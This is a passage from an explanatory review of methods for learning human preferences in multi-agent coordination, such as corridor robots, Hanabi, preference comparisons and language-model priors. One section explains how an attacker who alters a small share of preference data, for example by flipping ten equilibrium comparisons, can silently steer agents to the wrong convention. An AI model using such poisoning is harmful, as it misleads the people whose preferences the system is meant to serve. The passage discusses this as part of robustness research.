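The observer's assumptions about learning therefore matter a great deal. Giles and Chan tested a program in a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, where random guessing would be right 4% of the time. When the program wrongly treated a learner as an expert, the probability it gave the true reward barely rose above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The program did better when its assumptions were less wrong. In one case, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the wrong learning settings they tried.

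*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can be sure of in theory. It first considers a no-regret learner, whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed choice over time. An observer can predict the best action well by assuming it is the learner's most recent action. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is, because a learner who always chooses it behaves the same way whether its advantage is large or small.

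If the learner instead settles into the logit model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, provided that the rewards of all actions add up to a known total. Fixing the total is a harmless convention for a single decision maker, but in the corridor it would mean assuming in advance whether the extra term exists. Against a partner who keeps right, the two payoffs add up to 1 in the original game and to 5 with the extra 2 added to each.

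### Does a good score show that people are content?

A designer might assume that people like whatever helps them succeed, instead of inferring what they want. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this assumption with 241 people who played Hanabi. Each person played four games with each of two AI agents, from a pool of eight, and rated both as teammates. The researchers paid participants more for higher scores, which gave them a reason to care about the result.

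The score a person and an agent achieved together correlated at 0.35 with the person's teamwork rating, accounting for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Instantaneous coordination, a measure of how closely one player's action is related to the other's next action, correlated at 0.52, although the researchers calculated it only from games between AI agents. One of the eight agents played at random and got very low ratings. Without that agent, the two correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.33.

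Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came after it played one it should have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues suggest that people dislike moves that look irrational, even if those moves might help later.

Some other measures predicted people's ratings less well than the score did. An agent's average score with unrelated AI agents had almost no correlation with the ratings once the random agent was left out. The measures from AI-only games also have only one value per agent, so they can be compared across only eight agents, however many people took part. The best measure for these eight may not predict how people would rate a ninth.

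The study is good evidence that the task reward leaves out much of what people value in a partner. It is weaker evidence about equilibria, because the agents differed in skill as well as in the conventions they followed. A low rating could mean that a participant disliked an agent's convention, never worked out what it was, or was annoyed by the agent's mistakes.

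## Can comparisons of outcomes replace the hand-designed reward?

People who cannot write down a rule can often watch two clips and pick the better one. A program can fit a reward model to enough of these choices and use it in place of a hand-written formula. Comparisons can also reveal which of two equilibria people prefer, which observed behaviour often cannot. So far, researchers have mostly used comparisons to teach teams of agents the task itself. The main guarantees hold for any equilibrium of the learned rewards, including ones people do not want.

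### From choices to utilities

The usual model comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each outcome has a utility u, and the probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B is

P(A over B) = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)))

If the utilities are equal, the person picks each outcome half the time. The larger the difference, the more consistent the choices.

Suppose a second ward has its doors on the west wall, so its manager would want the robots on the right. She watches ten pairs of clips, each with one safe pass on the left and one on the right, and prefers the right in eight. The estimate that makes these answers most likely is

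u(Right, Right) − u(Left, Left) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

Ten comparisons leave this number very uncertain. Its standard error is √(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.79, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 2.94. Someone with no preference would give a split at least this lopsided 11% of the time. If she chose Right 80 times out of 100, the interval would narrow to 0.90 to 1.88. The direction of her preference is easier to learn than its size. If every choice probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers Right is 97% after the ten answers. These figures all assume that the answers are independent, which they aren't if she sees the same two clips ten times and remembers what she said.

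The size of the estimate also depends on how consistent the manager is. A careful judge with a slight preference might choose Right 49 times out of 50, which gives an estimate of 3.89, while a distracted judge with a strong preference might produce an estimate of only 1.39. To turn the estimate into a bonus, the designer needs to measure something else on the same scale. Suppose the manager also prefers a safe pass on the left to a bump in 99 of 100 comparisons, which gives ln 99 = 4.60. Her preference for Right is then worth 1.39/4.60 = 0.30 of a safe pass, and since the task reward for passing is 1, the bonus should be about 0.3. This works only if she is equally careful in both kinds of comparison.

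### What a joint comparison adds

When a nurse chooses a side, any payoff that depends only on her colleague's action is the same whichever side she picks, so her choice can't reveal it. When she compares (Left, Left) with (Right, Right), both people's actions change, so that payoff can affect her preference. In the ward with the hot air, where passing is worth 1 on the left and 3 on the right, a nurse who followed the Bradley-Terry formula would prefer (Right, Right) in 88% of comparisons, against 50% in the original corridor. Comparisons still can't reveal a constant added to every outcome, but that constant doesn't affect which equilibrium she prefers.

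Comparisons also let people express a preference without taking part. The manager can judge a clip of the corridor even if she never walks down it.

The two equilibria should appear in the same comparison, because comparing each one only with a bump may not show which the manager prefers. If the manager prefers the safe pass to the bump in ten out of ten comparisons on each side, the most likely value of both reward differences is infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no information about Left and Right.

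### From whole clips to single steps

A training program needs a reward at every step, but the manager judges whole clips. The standard solution treats the utility of a clip as the sum of its step rewards, but many sets of step rewards give the same sum. For example, if a robot brushes past a door in the fourth of ten steps, a penalty of 1 at that step and a penalty of 0.1 at every step explain the manager's dislike equally well. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparisons of other clips.

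Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary fitting produced sparse, spiky rewards that were hard to train on. They added a penalty for differences between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps. This makes training easier, but it relies on the assumption that the reward changes little from one step to the next, which is wrong if what matters is a single moment at a door.

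### A robot that asks its partner

*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that works beside one person and asks them to compare clips of the two working together. The paper describes this as a game with one shared reward, which only the human knows. The robot fits a reward model to the human's choices, trains on the model's rewards, and rescores its stored experience whenever the model changes. Only the robot is learning, so the method doesn't need to divide credit between agents.

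The human is supposed to have worked out in advance which pairs of strategies are acceptable. In the simplest case, which Bhambri and colleagues call specified orchestration, the human will play only one strategy, and the robot can observe it throughout training. The human has already selected an equilibrium, so the robot only has to find its own strategy in that equilibrium.

One of Bhambri and colleagues' tests is close to the ward manager's problem. On a simulated three-lane highway, a robot car has to overtake the human's car and merge back in front of it. The human wants it to use a particular lane, though it could also complete the task through another. Bhambri and colleagues ran three existing algorithms on this task and on simulated walking robots whose joints the human and the robot share. All three did best under specified orchestration. Scores fell when the simulated human switched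 between three strategies from one episode to the next, and fell sharply when the robot could no longer see the human's actions and filled in random ones. In the corridor, a robot that chose its own side at random and imagined a random partner would show the manager a bump in half its clips and (Right, Right) in only a quarter.

A program supplied both the human's actions and all the preference labels, using reward functions that the researchers had written or that came with the simulator. The highway test therefore shows that an algorithm can recover a lane preference already written as a formula.

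Bhambri and colleagues also studied 20 real people, but these participants played a cooking game with a helper agent and did not label any clips. Ten kept to their own way of fetching a bowl, and all ten finished the task. Six adapted to the helper, and only two of them finished. When participants followed a fixed plan, everyone finished, and they reported less mental effort and frustration. This suggests people would rather settle on one joint plan than keep adapting. However, the game highlighted the next step of the fixed plan in red, which would make any plan easier to follow.

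### One judge for the whole team

When several agents are learning, a single verdict on the team doesn't identify which of them deserves the credit. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, tackle this with recorded pairs of team clips, each with one label for the better clip. They don't fit a separate reward model. Instead they learn Q(s, a), the value of taking joint action a in situation s, including everything that follows, and V(s), the value of the situation itself. The reward is then

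r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average V of the next situation)

where γ is the discount factor. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets them fit Q directly to the labels.

The method divides the credit by giving each agent its own value function and adding these up with non-negative weights, which a small network calculates for each situation and joint action. Each agent then learns to imitate its own part of the recorded joint actions, each weighted by e^((Q − V)/β), so it mostly copies those that turned out to be valuable. The parameter β sets how selective the agent is.

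In a game like the corridor, this last step can undo the coordination. Suppose both robots kept right in half the recorded encounters and left in the other half, and (Right, Right) is worth 1.39 more than (Left, Left). With β = 1, the encounters on the right count four times as much as those on the left, so each robot learns to keep right with probability 0.8. The robots choose independently, so they bump into each other 32% of the time. A smaller β would help, as would having each robot always take its most likely action. Bui and colleagues prove that the agents' separate policies are jointly optimal for this imitation objective, but only among policies in which the agents choose independently.

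They tested the method on 19 simulated battles in the video game StarCraft II, using 2,000 pairs of clips for each. With labels from a simple rule, the method had the highest win rate in 16 battles. The margins were often small compared with the variation between results. In one battle, for example, it won 74.4% of games and the next-best method won 71.1%, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points.

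No person labelled these clips, and Bui and colleagues report that no human-labelled preference dataset existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. They used a rule that marked whichever clip came from better players as preferred. In a second version, the language model GPT-4o chose between written descriptions of the clips, and the win rate rose in 18 of the 19 battles. Both sets of labels distinguish good play from bad play, as a task reward does, but nobody asked for a choice between two equally good ways of winning.

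### One judge for each agent

A person may find it hard to judge a whole team at once. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own judge, who compares two clips by how well that agent did its job and helped the others. Their method, MAGPIE, fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each agent, adds up the models' outputs, and trains the team on the total with a standard algorithm, QMIX. It collects new comparisons as the agents improve, so the reward models stay accurate on the agents' current behaviour.

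The judges here were also programs. In a simulated phone factory, for example, the judge for the first station scored the station's output and the completion rate of the whole line, with penalties for overflowing buffers and energy use. MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true task reward, both in the factory and on three tasks in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. Mu and colleagues had written the judges' rules to measure contributions to the task, so this result shows that reward models can reconstruct a known task reward from comparisons.

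MAGPIE also outperformed a method with a single judge for the whole team. But whenever the agents' own judges disagreed, Mu and colleagues gave the single judge a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by information. The result shows how much guessing in those cases hurts performance, but it isn't evidence that real people would guess.

Adding up the reward models creates a further problem when the judges want different equilibria. Suppose one judge prefers Left in nine of ten comparisons and the other prefers Right in seven of ten. The estimated reward differences are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln(7/3) = 0.85, so the total favours Left by 1.35, even though the second judge may care just as much and answer less consistently. Mu and colleagues avoid such conflicts by assuming that a judge prefers a change to one agent's behaviour exactly when it improves the team's result.

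### Which outcomes the data must include

Zhang and colleagues asked what a fixed set of comparisons must contain for a program to find a Nash equilibrium. Each pair of clips has one label per agent. With a single agent, it is enough for the clips to cover the best policy, because the program can treat anything missing from the clips as bad. They prove that covering an equilibrium is not enough when there are several agents.

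In the corridor, for example, suppose every clip shows both people on the left or both on the right, so no clip shows anyone switching sides alone, and the labels rate these outcomes equally good. The data fit a game in which mismatches give 2 to whoever keeps left and 0 to the other person, so that (Left, Left) is the only equilibrium. They fit the mirror-image game equally well, where (Right, Right) is the only equilibrium. A robot that keeps left with probability p gives up 1 − p in the first game and p in the second, so no value of p is good in both games.

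Zhang and colleagues use the term "unilateral coverage" for the condition that does suffice. The data must cover an equilibrium and everything that can happen when a single agent departs from it. This is much less than covering every possible outcome. For example, if ten robots each choose Left or Right, there are 1,024 joint outcomes, but covering "all Left" and its single departures takes only 11.

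The algorithm in the proof looks for a policy with a small Nash gap, the total amount the agents could gain if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs. It uses a pessimistic estimate of the gap to be safe. This algorithm would take too long to run in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler one that penalises behaviour rare in the data. The simpler algorithm performed better with unilateral data, and adding what they call trivial trajectories to expert demonstrations also improved the results significantly.

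Unilateral coverage is enough to find an equilibrium but not to choose between equilibria. In the two-person corridor, clips of (Left, Left) and the two kinds of bump satisfy the condition, and the only outcome missing is (Right, Right), the one the second manager wants. To learn her preference, the program needs clips of both equilibria. For the ten robots, covering "all Left", "all Right" and the single departures from each takes 22 outcomes, far fewer than the 1,024 possible outcomes.

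### When some of the data are false

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to data tampered with by an attacker, who may inspect the whole dataset and alter a fraction ε of it, both clips and labels. If the original data covered every policy well, the paper's method bounds the part of the Nash gap due to tampering roughly in proportion to ε. With only unilateral coverage, the bound grows with √ε. Reducing the altered share from 4% to 1% cuts the bound to about a quarter with full coverage, but only to half with unilateral coverage.

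These guarantees don't protect a preference between equilibria. Suppose ten of a dataset's 1,000 comparisons are between (Left, Left) and (Right, Right). An attacker who alters 1% of the data can reverse all ten. The robots then learn the wrong side, but their Nash gap is still zero because neither robot can gain by switching alone. One careless person who mislabelled those ten pairs would have the same effect.

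Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly using a shared random signal, that no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore. In the corridor, one such plan is for both robots to follow a screen that shows them the same randomly chosen direction, "Left" or "Right", whatever the odds. Because this requirement is weaker than Nash equilibrium, it leaves even more outcomes to choose between.

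### An equilibrium, but which one?

Suppose a program has learned the second manager's preference correctly and adds the bonus of 0.3 whenever both robots keep right.

| | Other keeps Left | Other keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep Right** | 0, 0 | 1.3, 1.3 |

(Right, Right) is now better for both robots and is also risk-dominant. But (Left, Left) is still an equilibrium, and so is a mixture in which each robot keeps left 57% of the time. All three have a Nash gap of zero. The first algorithm that Nika and colleagues describe returns any policy with the smallest estimated gap, so even with perfect estimates it could return any of the three.

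Mu and colleagues' first theorem has the same limitation. They prove that an idealised procedure, which changes one agent's policy at a time whenever that agent's judge prefers the result, stops at a Nash equilibrium. If the robots start at (Left, Left), changing either robot's policy causes a bump, so its judge rejects the change. The procedure stops there because it never shows the judges (Right, Right), which both would have preferred.

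Mu and colleagues' practical method does better in principle, because it tries to maximise the total learned reward, which is highest at (Right, Right). But training can miss that maximum. Robots that learn from each other's past choices will still keep left if they start out keeping left more than 57% of the time. Mu and colleagues prove that their training converges to the best policy, but they assume that the value of a joint action is the sum of separate values for each agent. That assumption fails in the corridor, because the value of one robot's choice depends on whether the other robot makes the same choice.

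A designer could instead use the task reward to determine which outcomes are equilibria, then have the manager compare clips of those equilibria. Her answers would only have to rank the equilibria, so the exact size of the bonus would matter less. With ten kinds of encounter there are 1,024 conventions, but if her preference about one kind doesn't depend on the others, she only has to compare ten pairs of clips, repeating each comparison enough times to allow for mistakes. If she wants the robots to use the same side everywhere, she has to compare whole conventions.

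Ranking also assumes that her preferences are consistent. She might prefer convention A to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance because each comparison draws her attention to a different feature. No set of utilities fits such a cycle, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula would give all three conventions similar values, so the cycle would not be visible in the result.

### A different game with a similar name

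Nash learning from human feedback is a method for training language models when preferences are cyclic. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, plus the other policy's penalty. One policy's gain is therefore the other's loss. Without the penalties, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative.

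The two players exist only during training, to find one good policy for answering prompts. Their game has exactly one equilibrium if it includes the penalties and every policy can produce the same answers as the reference model, so the designer doesn't have to choose between several. The corridor robots, however, are separate agents that have to act together after training, in a game with more than one equilibrium.

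## Can a language model turn words or examples into the missing preference?

A ward manager can say "keep left," but a training program needs something it can compute at every step. A large language model, which is trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, can provide this by judging which actions fit the instruction. It can also suggest, from a few examples, what the person was trying to achieve, because its training text describes what people usually want. It may therefore be wrong about a manager who wants something else.

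### From an instruction to a prior

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use an instruction to steer training toward one equilibrium. In their method, instructRL, a person writes one instruction before training starts. At each step, a simple program describes in words what the agent has observed and what it could do next. The language model scores how well each action a fits the instruction and the situation, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

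p(a) ∝ e^(β · score of a)

A larger β shifts more probability towards high-scoring actions. The probabilities form a prior, the agent's leaning before it learns anything from reward. Given the instruction "keep left" and the description "a robot is coming towards you", the model might assign probabilities of 0.9 to Left and 0.1 to Right.

The prior enters Q-learning, which estimates each action's value Q, through the choice of action:

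chosen action = the a with the largest Q(a) + w log p(a)

The weight w sets how much the prior counts. Hu and Sadigh use the same rule to predict the agent's next action when they update Q, but they don't add w log p to the reward. Q therefore estimates task reward alone, and an agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly following the instruction, as it could with a badly written preference reward.

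In policy-gradient training, which adjusts the action probabilities π directly, the agent instead maximises

expected task reward − w · KL(π ‖ p)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from the prior. (One of the paper's two formulas prints this term with the opposite sign.)

### Breaking the tie

Suppose Left has prior probability 0.9 in the corridor game. The prior adds w ln 0.9 to the value of Left and w ln 0.1 to the value of Right. If the two values were equal before this addition, Left is chosen. Right is chosen only if its original value was higher by more than w ln 9, or about 2.2w.

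A weak prior can select an equilibrium because the values are equal at the start of training. Both robots go left, passing earns them 1, and from then on the task reward alone makes Left the better choice. The designer can then reduce w to zero without changing what the robots do.

With w = 0.25, the prior has the same effect as a bonus of 0.55 for keeping left. A robot prefers Left as long as its partner goes left more than about 23% of the time. Like the bonus, the prior can't move two robots that have already settled on Right unless it is strong enough to make a robot keep left even when its partner always keeps right, which requires w above 0.455.

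In the policy-gradient version, the best π copies the prior when the values are equal, so the robot keeps left 90% of the time. Its partner then does better by keeping left too, which makes left the more valuable choice for the robot, and the robot soon keeps left almost all the time.

Hu and Sadigh first tested the Q-learning version on a small game, Say-Select. Five balls are each worth 1 or −1. Alice sees the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob is blindfolded and either picks up a ball or quits. Each ball he picks goes back on the table, now worth −1. The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and quit when she repeats a number. But Alice could also use a code, such as saying "1" for ball 3 and "2" for ball 5. There are 120 ways to match the five numbers to the five balls, and all are equally good if Bob knows the code.

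Bob was told to select the same number as his partner. Only Bob had a prior, which came from GPT-J, a small model with 6 billion parameters. With this prior, all ten training runs reached the natural solution, while ordinary Q-learning found codes that worked just as well but were hard for a person to guess.

The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and GPT-J received only Alice's latest number, so it couldn't detect when she had repeated herself. Bob learned to quit from the task reward. Picking up a ball worth −1 scores one point less than quitting, and with w = 0.25 the prior could outweigh that difference only if it made picking up the ball more than 55 times as likely as quitting.

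### Two conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the card game where players see every hand but their own, experienced players often use colour hints to mark cards to play and number hints to mark cards to save. The reverse convention works equally well. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention and trained separate agents on them.

A version of GPT-3.5 received only the partner's last action, because it could not handle a description of the whole game. It then answered whether the agent should take each possible next action, with "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0. In the Q-learning version, these scores made an approved action worth 0.15 points more than a rejected one at the start of training and less than 0.01 by the end. A correctly played card is worth 1 point, so the language model's prior was weak throughout.

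The instructed agents relied mainly on the kind of hint their instruction named, while an uninstructed agent used both. When playing with copies of themselves, the colour agents scored 23.78 out of 25 and the number agents 23.92, compared with 23.96 without an instruction. The instruction therefore determined which of two conventions the agents used while barely lowering their scores. All the agents started from an agent that already knew how to play but had no conventions, which made it easier for the prior to steer them towards either one.

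The method tolerated mistakes by the language model. With a simpler instruction, GPT-3.5 got about 3% of the answers wrong, and the resulting agents played almost perfectly with agents trained on correct answers. Flipping 10% to 15% of the answers at random also did no noticeable harm. But random errors partly cancel out, and the errors of a model that misunderstood which convention the person wanted would not, because they would all be in the same direction.

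Adding the prior after training lowered an agent's score when it played with a copy of itself, and barely helped it play with agents trained on the instruction. This is because training had already broken the tie the prior was meant to break. In the corridor, for example, a robot that has learned to expect partners on the right no longer values both sides equally.

### What the instruction did for human partners

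Ten people then each played three games in random order. They played one with an uninstructed agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they couldn't see, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score (out of 25) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
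| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Excluding lost games, which score 0, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so reading the instruction helped mainly by preventing misunderstandings that led to losses.

Training the agents on the instruction didn't help people who hadn't seen it. The experiment is good evidence that people play better with an agent when they know its convention, and that a convention short enough to write down is easy to share. It doesn't show that the agents played the convention the participants preferred, since the researchers wrote both instructions and didn't ask the participants which one they wanted.

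An instruction already states part of the goal. With instructRL, the designer doesn't have to turn "keep left" into a formula, but someone still has to know that the manager wants to keep left.

### A language model as the judge

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to supply the reward. After each episode, GPT-3 receives the task, the user's description or examples, and an account of what happened. It outputs "yes" if the outcome fits the description or examples and "no" if it doesn't, which become rewards of 1 and 0.

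The experiment used four classic two-player games, including the stag hunt, and four goals: the highest total payoff, equal payoffs, the best result for the worse-off player, and Pareto-optimality, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. GPT-3 identified the outcomes that met the goal 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt left the goal out. Agents trained on its answers chose a suitable outcome 88% of the time, compared with 54% when the prompt left the goal out. The agents did better than GPT-3 because they needed only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to name the correct outcomes without including a wrong one.

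For equilibrium selection, that is a serious gap in the test. In the corridor, (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) both satisfy all four goals, so an agent that picked either would get a perfect score. What the manager wants can't be expressed through these goals, just as it can't be expressed through payoff dominance.

Examples can carry information that payoffs don't. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Users had hidden thresholds, such as rejecting anything below 30% or below 60%. From ten labelled examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small conventional model trained on the same data. From a single example, it did much better than the conventional model, but only if the example came with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average. A rejected offer of 20%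 fits both thresholds, so that example alone doesn't show which one the user has.

In the most personal test, ten people each chose a negotiating style for an agent, such as "polite" or "stubborn", then labelled three sample negotiations and explained each label. The agent trained on a person's own labels scored 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, and one trained on the reversed labels scored 1.56. This shows that a few examples can steer a model toward one person's wishes. But the users had already named the style, and an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline. The study didn't include an agent that behaved as a typical user would like.

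### Inferring an intent nobody stated

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts from behaviour, with no instruction. A robot that sees someone pack a paintbrush for an art class may learn to pack paintbrushes rather than what the class needs. For the next class, the robot should also pack modelling clay, which looks nothing like a paintbrush, and leave out a toothbrush, which looks like one.

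GIFT shows a language model, GPT-4o, pairs of recorded movements in the same scene: one the person preferred and one a basic planner would have produced, such as the shortest path. Comparing them filters out whatever they share, such as the fact that the arm moves at all. The model suggests three possible motivations, ranked by likelihood, such as wanting to pack art supplies. It then matches each new object, such as clay, to a training object that plays the same role, such as a paintbrush, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot scores new plans with the reward it learned earlier, treating the clay as the paintbrush.

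Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They measured how often the adapted reward picked the preferred movement from a pair, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without showing it an inferred intent. GIFT's lead over the last of these matters most here because it shows that the examples added something to the model's general knowledge. In the backpack task, GIFT could also serve two people, one packing art supplies and the other reading material.

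Amin and colleagues recreated two of the tasks with a real robot arm and had each method choose among four held-out objects. GIFT favoured the clay when the person was packing art supplies and a phone when the person was storing valuables. In the simulations, the researchers wrote a formula that determined which movements the "person" preferred.

All of these tasks involve one robot, so GIFT hasn't been tested on choosing between equilibria, but the idea carries over to the ward. Suppose the manager approves clips of loaded robots passing on the left, and the contrasting clips show them passing on the right, close to the patients' doors. A model might infer that she wants heavy loads kept away from doors. In a second ward with its doors on the west wall, the robots would then need to pass on the right, and they could switch sides without new clips. A reward fitted only to the side of the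 corridor would still send them left.

But the approved clips fit "follow the ward's custom of keeping left" just as well. The model has to pick the explanation that seems more plausible, so it again relies on what a typical person would want. The prompt also tells GPT-4o to describe categories and avoid naming particular objects, so someone who wanted only the paintbrush would get the clay too. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intents can be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or abstain when confidence is low. They prove a limit on the error from matching objects, but that limit takes the inferred intent as given.

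### Do language models pick what people pick?

To fill in what a person leaves unsaid, a model should at least know the usual conventions. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from a 2010 study of around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a few options, and two players win if they choose the same one without communicating.

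Models often agreed with each other as well as people did, but sometimes on a different answer from the one people chose. When asked to coordinate on a prize, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. When the options were four American states and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whatever came first in the list. When the prompt encouraged the models to pick the odd one out, they chose Ontario almost every time. Their coordination score was then 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but a person who chose Florida would almost never have matched them.

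A better test is to mix the model's answers with people's. The normalised coordination index multiplies the chance that two random players match by the number of options, so random choice gives about 1. People in Nottingham averaged 2.18 when asked to coordinate. Mixing in answers from the model GPT-oss-120B lowered the index by 0.87. With five options, that means the chance of a match fell from 44% to 26%. Telling the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham reduced the drop in the index to 0.49.

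That prompt changed two things at once, because the basic version had told the model it was paired with another language model. Some of the odd answers may therefore be reasonable guesses about what another language model would choose. Either way, a designer who wants a human convention should say so in the prompt. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With the Nottingham prompt, GPT-oss-120B sometimes reasoned its way to 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, whereas most people asked to guess a partner's choice said 2000.

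Models might instead learn a person's conventions through repeated interaction. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns over 50 rounds describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Among the 109 participants in the first experiment, human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93% and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 models improved from 56% to 99% but still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

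People mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied on geometry. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed. In a second experiment with 142 people, a prompt asking GPT-5 for short comparisons made its messages somewhat more successful and as brief as human ones, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still did worse than pairs of people.

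Language models also fail to coordinate with each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on nine coordination problems and describes an agent settling on an arbitrary convention that other agents didn't share. Failures seen in a simple game called Cat and Dog also appeared in Hanabi.

### A typical person's preference

The main objection to using a language model here is that it supplies what a typical person would want. In a country that drives on the right, it will probably suggest that the robots keep right, even though the ward manager wants them on the left. The tie in the task reward makes this worse, because even a 51% probability on Right is enough to select it. Training won't reveal the mistake, just as it wouldn't reveal a bonus for the wrong side.

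Ordinary preference training has a similar bias. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *A-IPO* that when a majority and a minority rank two answers in opposite order, no single scoring function can satisfy both, and standard methods tend to favor the majority. They train a separate module to infer the intent behind each request, and reward answers that resemble the inferred intent. On their own benchmark, this raised the win rate by up to 24.8 points.

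One of their examples asks which drink most likely caused a man named Ali Khalid's liver disease. The module is supposed to take his cultural background into account instead of assuming the majority's habits. But it learns only a likely background from the request, so it substitutes the typical habits of a smaller group, which Ali Khalid may not share.

There is good evidence that models can depart from the typical answer when the input supports a different one. Hu and Sadigh got either Hanabi convention by changing the instruction, and in GIFT the inferred intent did better than the model's common sense. Starting from a typical preference also does little harm if evidence can override it. Suppose the model gives Left a probability of 0.1, and the manager, who answers each comparison correctly 80% of the time, then picks Left twice. Each answer multiplies the odds of Left by 4, so the two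 together raise its probability to 64%. Even from a starting probability of 0.001, five such answers would make Left the more likely choice. instructRL doesn't update its prior this way, so the designer would have to add that step.

The harder case is a preference whose reason isn't in the data. The manager may want the robots on the left because one patient by the east wall is frightened of them. If the clips don't show him, a model can still propose a sensible reason, such as keeping heavy loads away from doors, and the robots will keep left as she wants. But when he moves to a bed by the west wall, they will still keep left even though she now wants them on the right.

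## When should the system ask, and whom?

The clips don't show the patient who is frightened of the robots, but the manager could mention him if the system asked her. Her time is limited, so the system has to decide whether her answer would be worth the interruption.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.73 to Left, and choosing the wrong side in an encounter incurs a loss of 1. If the robot keeps left without asking, its expected loss is 0.27. If it asks the manager first and her answer is truthful and decisive, it will always choose correctly, so asking is worthwhile when the loss from asking is less than 0.27. If the same choice applies to a thousand encounters, that threshold rises to 270.

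*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule:

net value of a question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now − cost of asking

The system asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has positive net value. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people behave similarly, asking when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything relevant.

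An answer that can't change the decision has no value. Suppose the manager is distracted and answers correctly only 80% of the time. If the robot's belief in Left is 0.73, asking her lowers the chance of a mistake from 27% to 20%, so her answer is worth 0.07. At a belief of 0.88, her answer is worth nothing, because the robot would still favour Left if she said "Right".

The same calculation helps decide whom to ask. If the manager is busy, the robot could ask a nurse what the manager wants. But if nurses get this right only 60% of the time, a nurse's answer of "Right" would lower the robot's belief in Left only from 0.73 to 0.64, and the robot would still keep left. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when several tasks depend on one person, an agent that looks for missing information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks.

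Sometimes it is better to act and let the person correct any mistake. Suppose a question and a correction are each a loss of 0.1 to the manager. If one pass on the wrong side does only 0.1 of harm before she corrects it, acting has an expected loss of 0.27 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.054. That is less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the robot shouldn't ask. If that pass does 1 of harm, for example by hitting a patient, the expected loss rises to 0.297 and the robot should ask. Relying on corrections also requires the manager to see the mistake.

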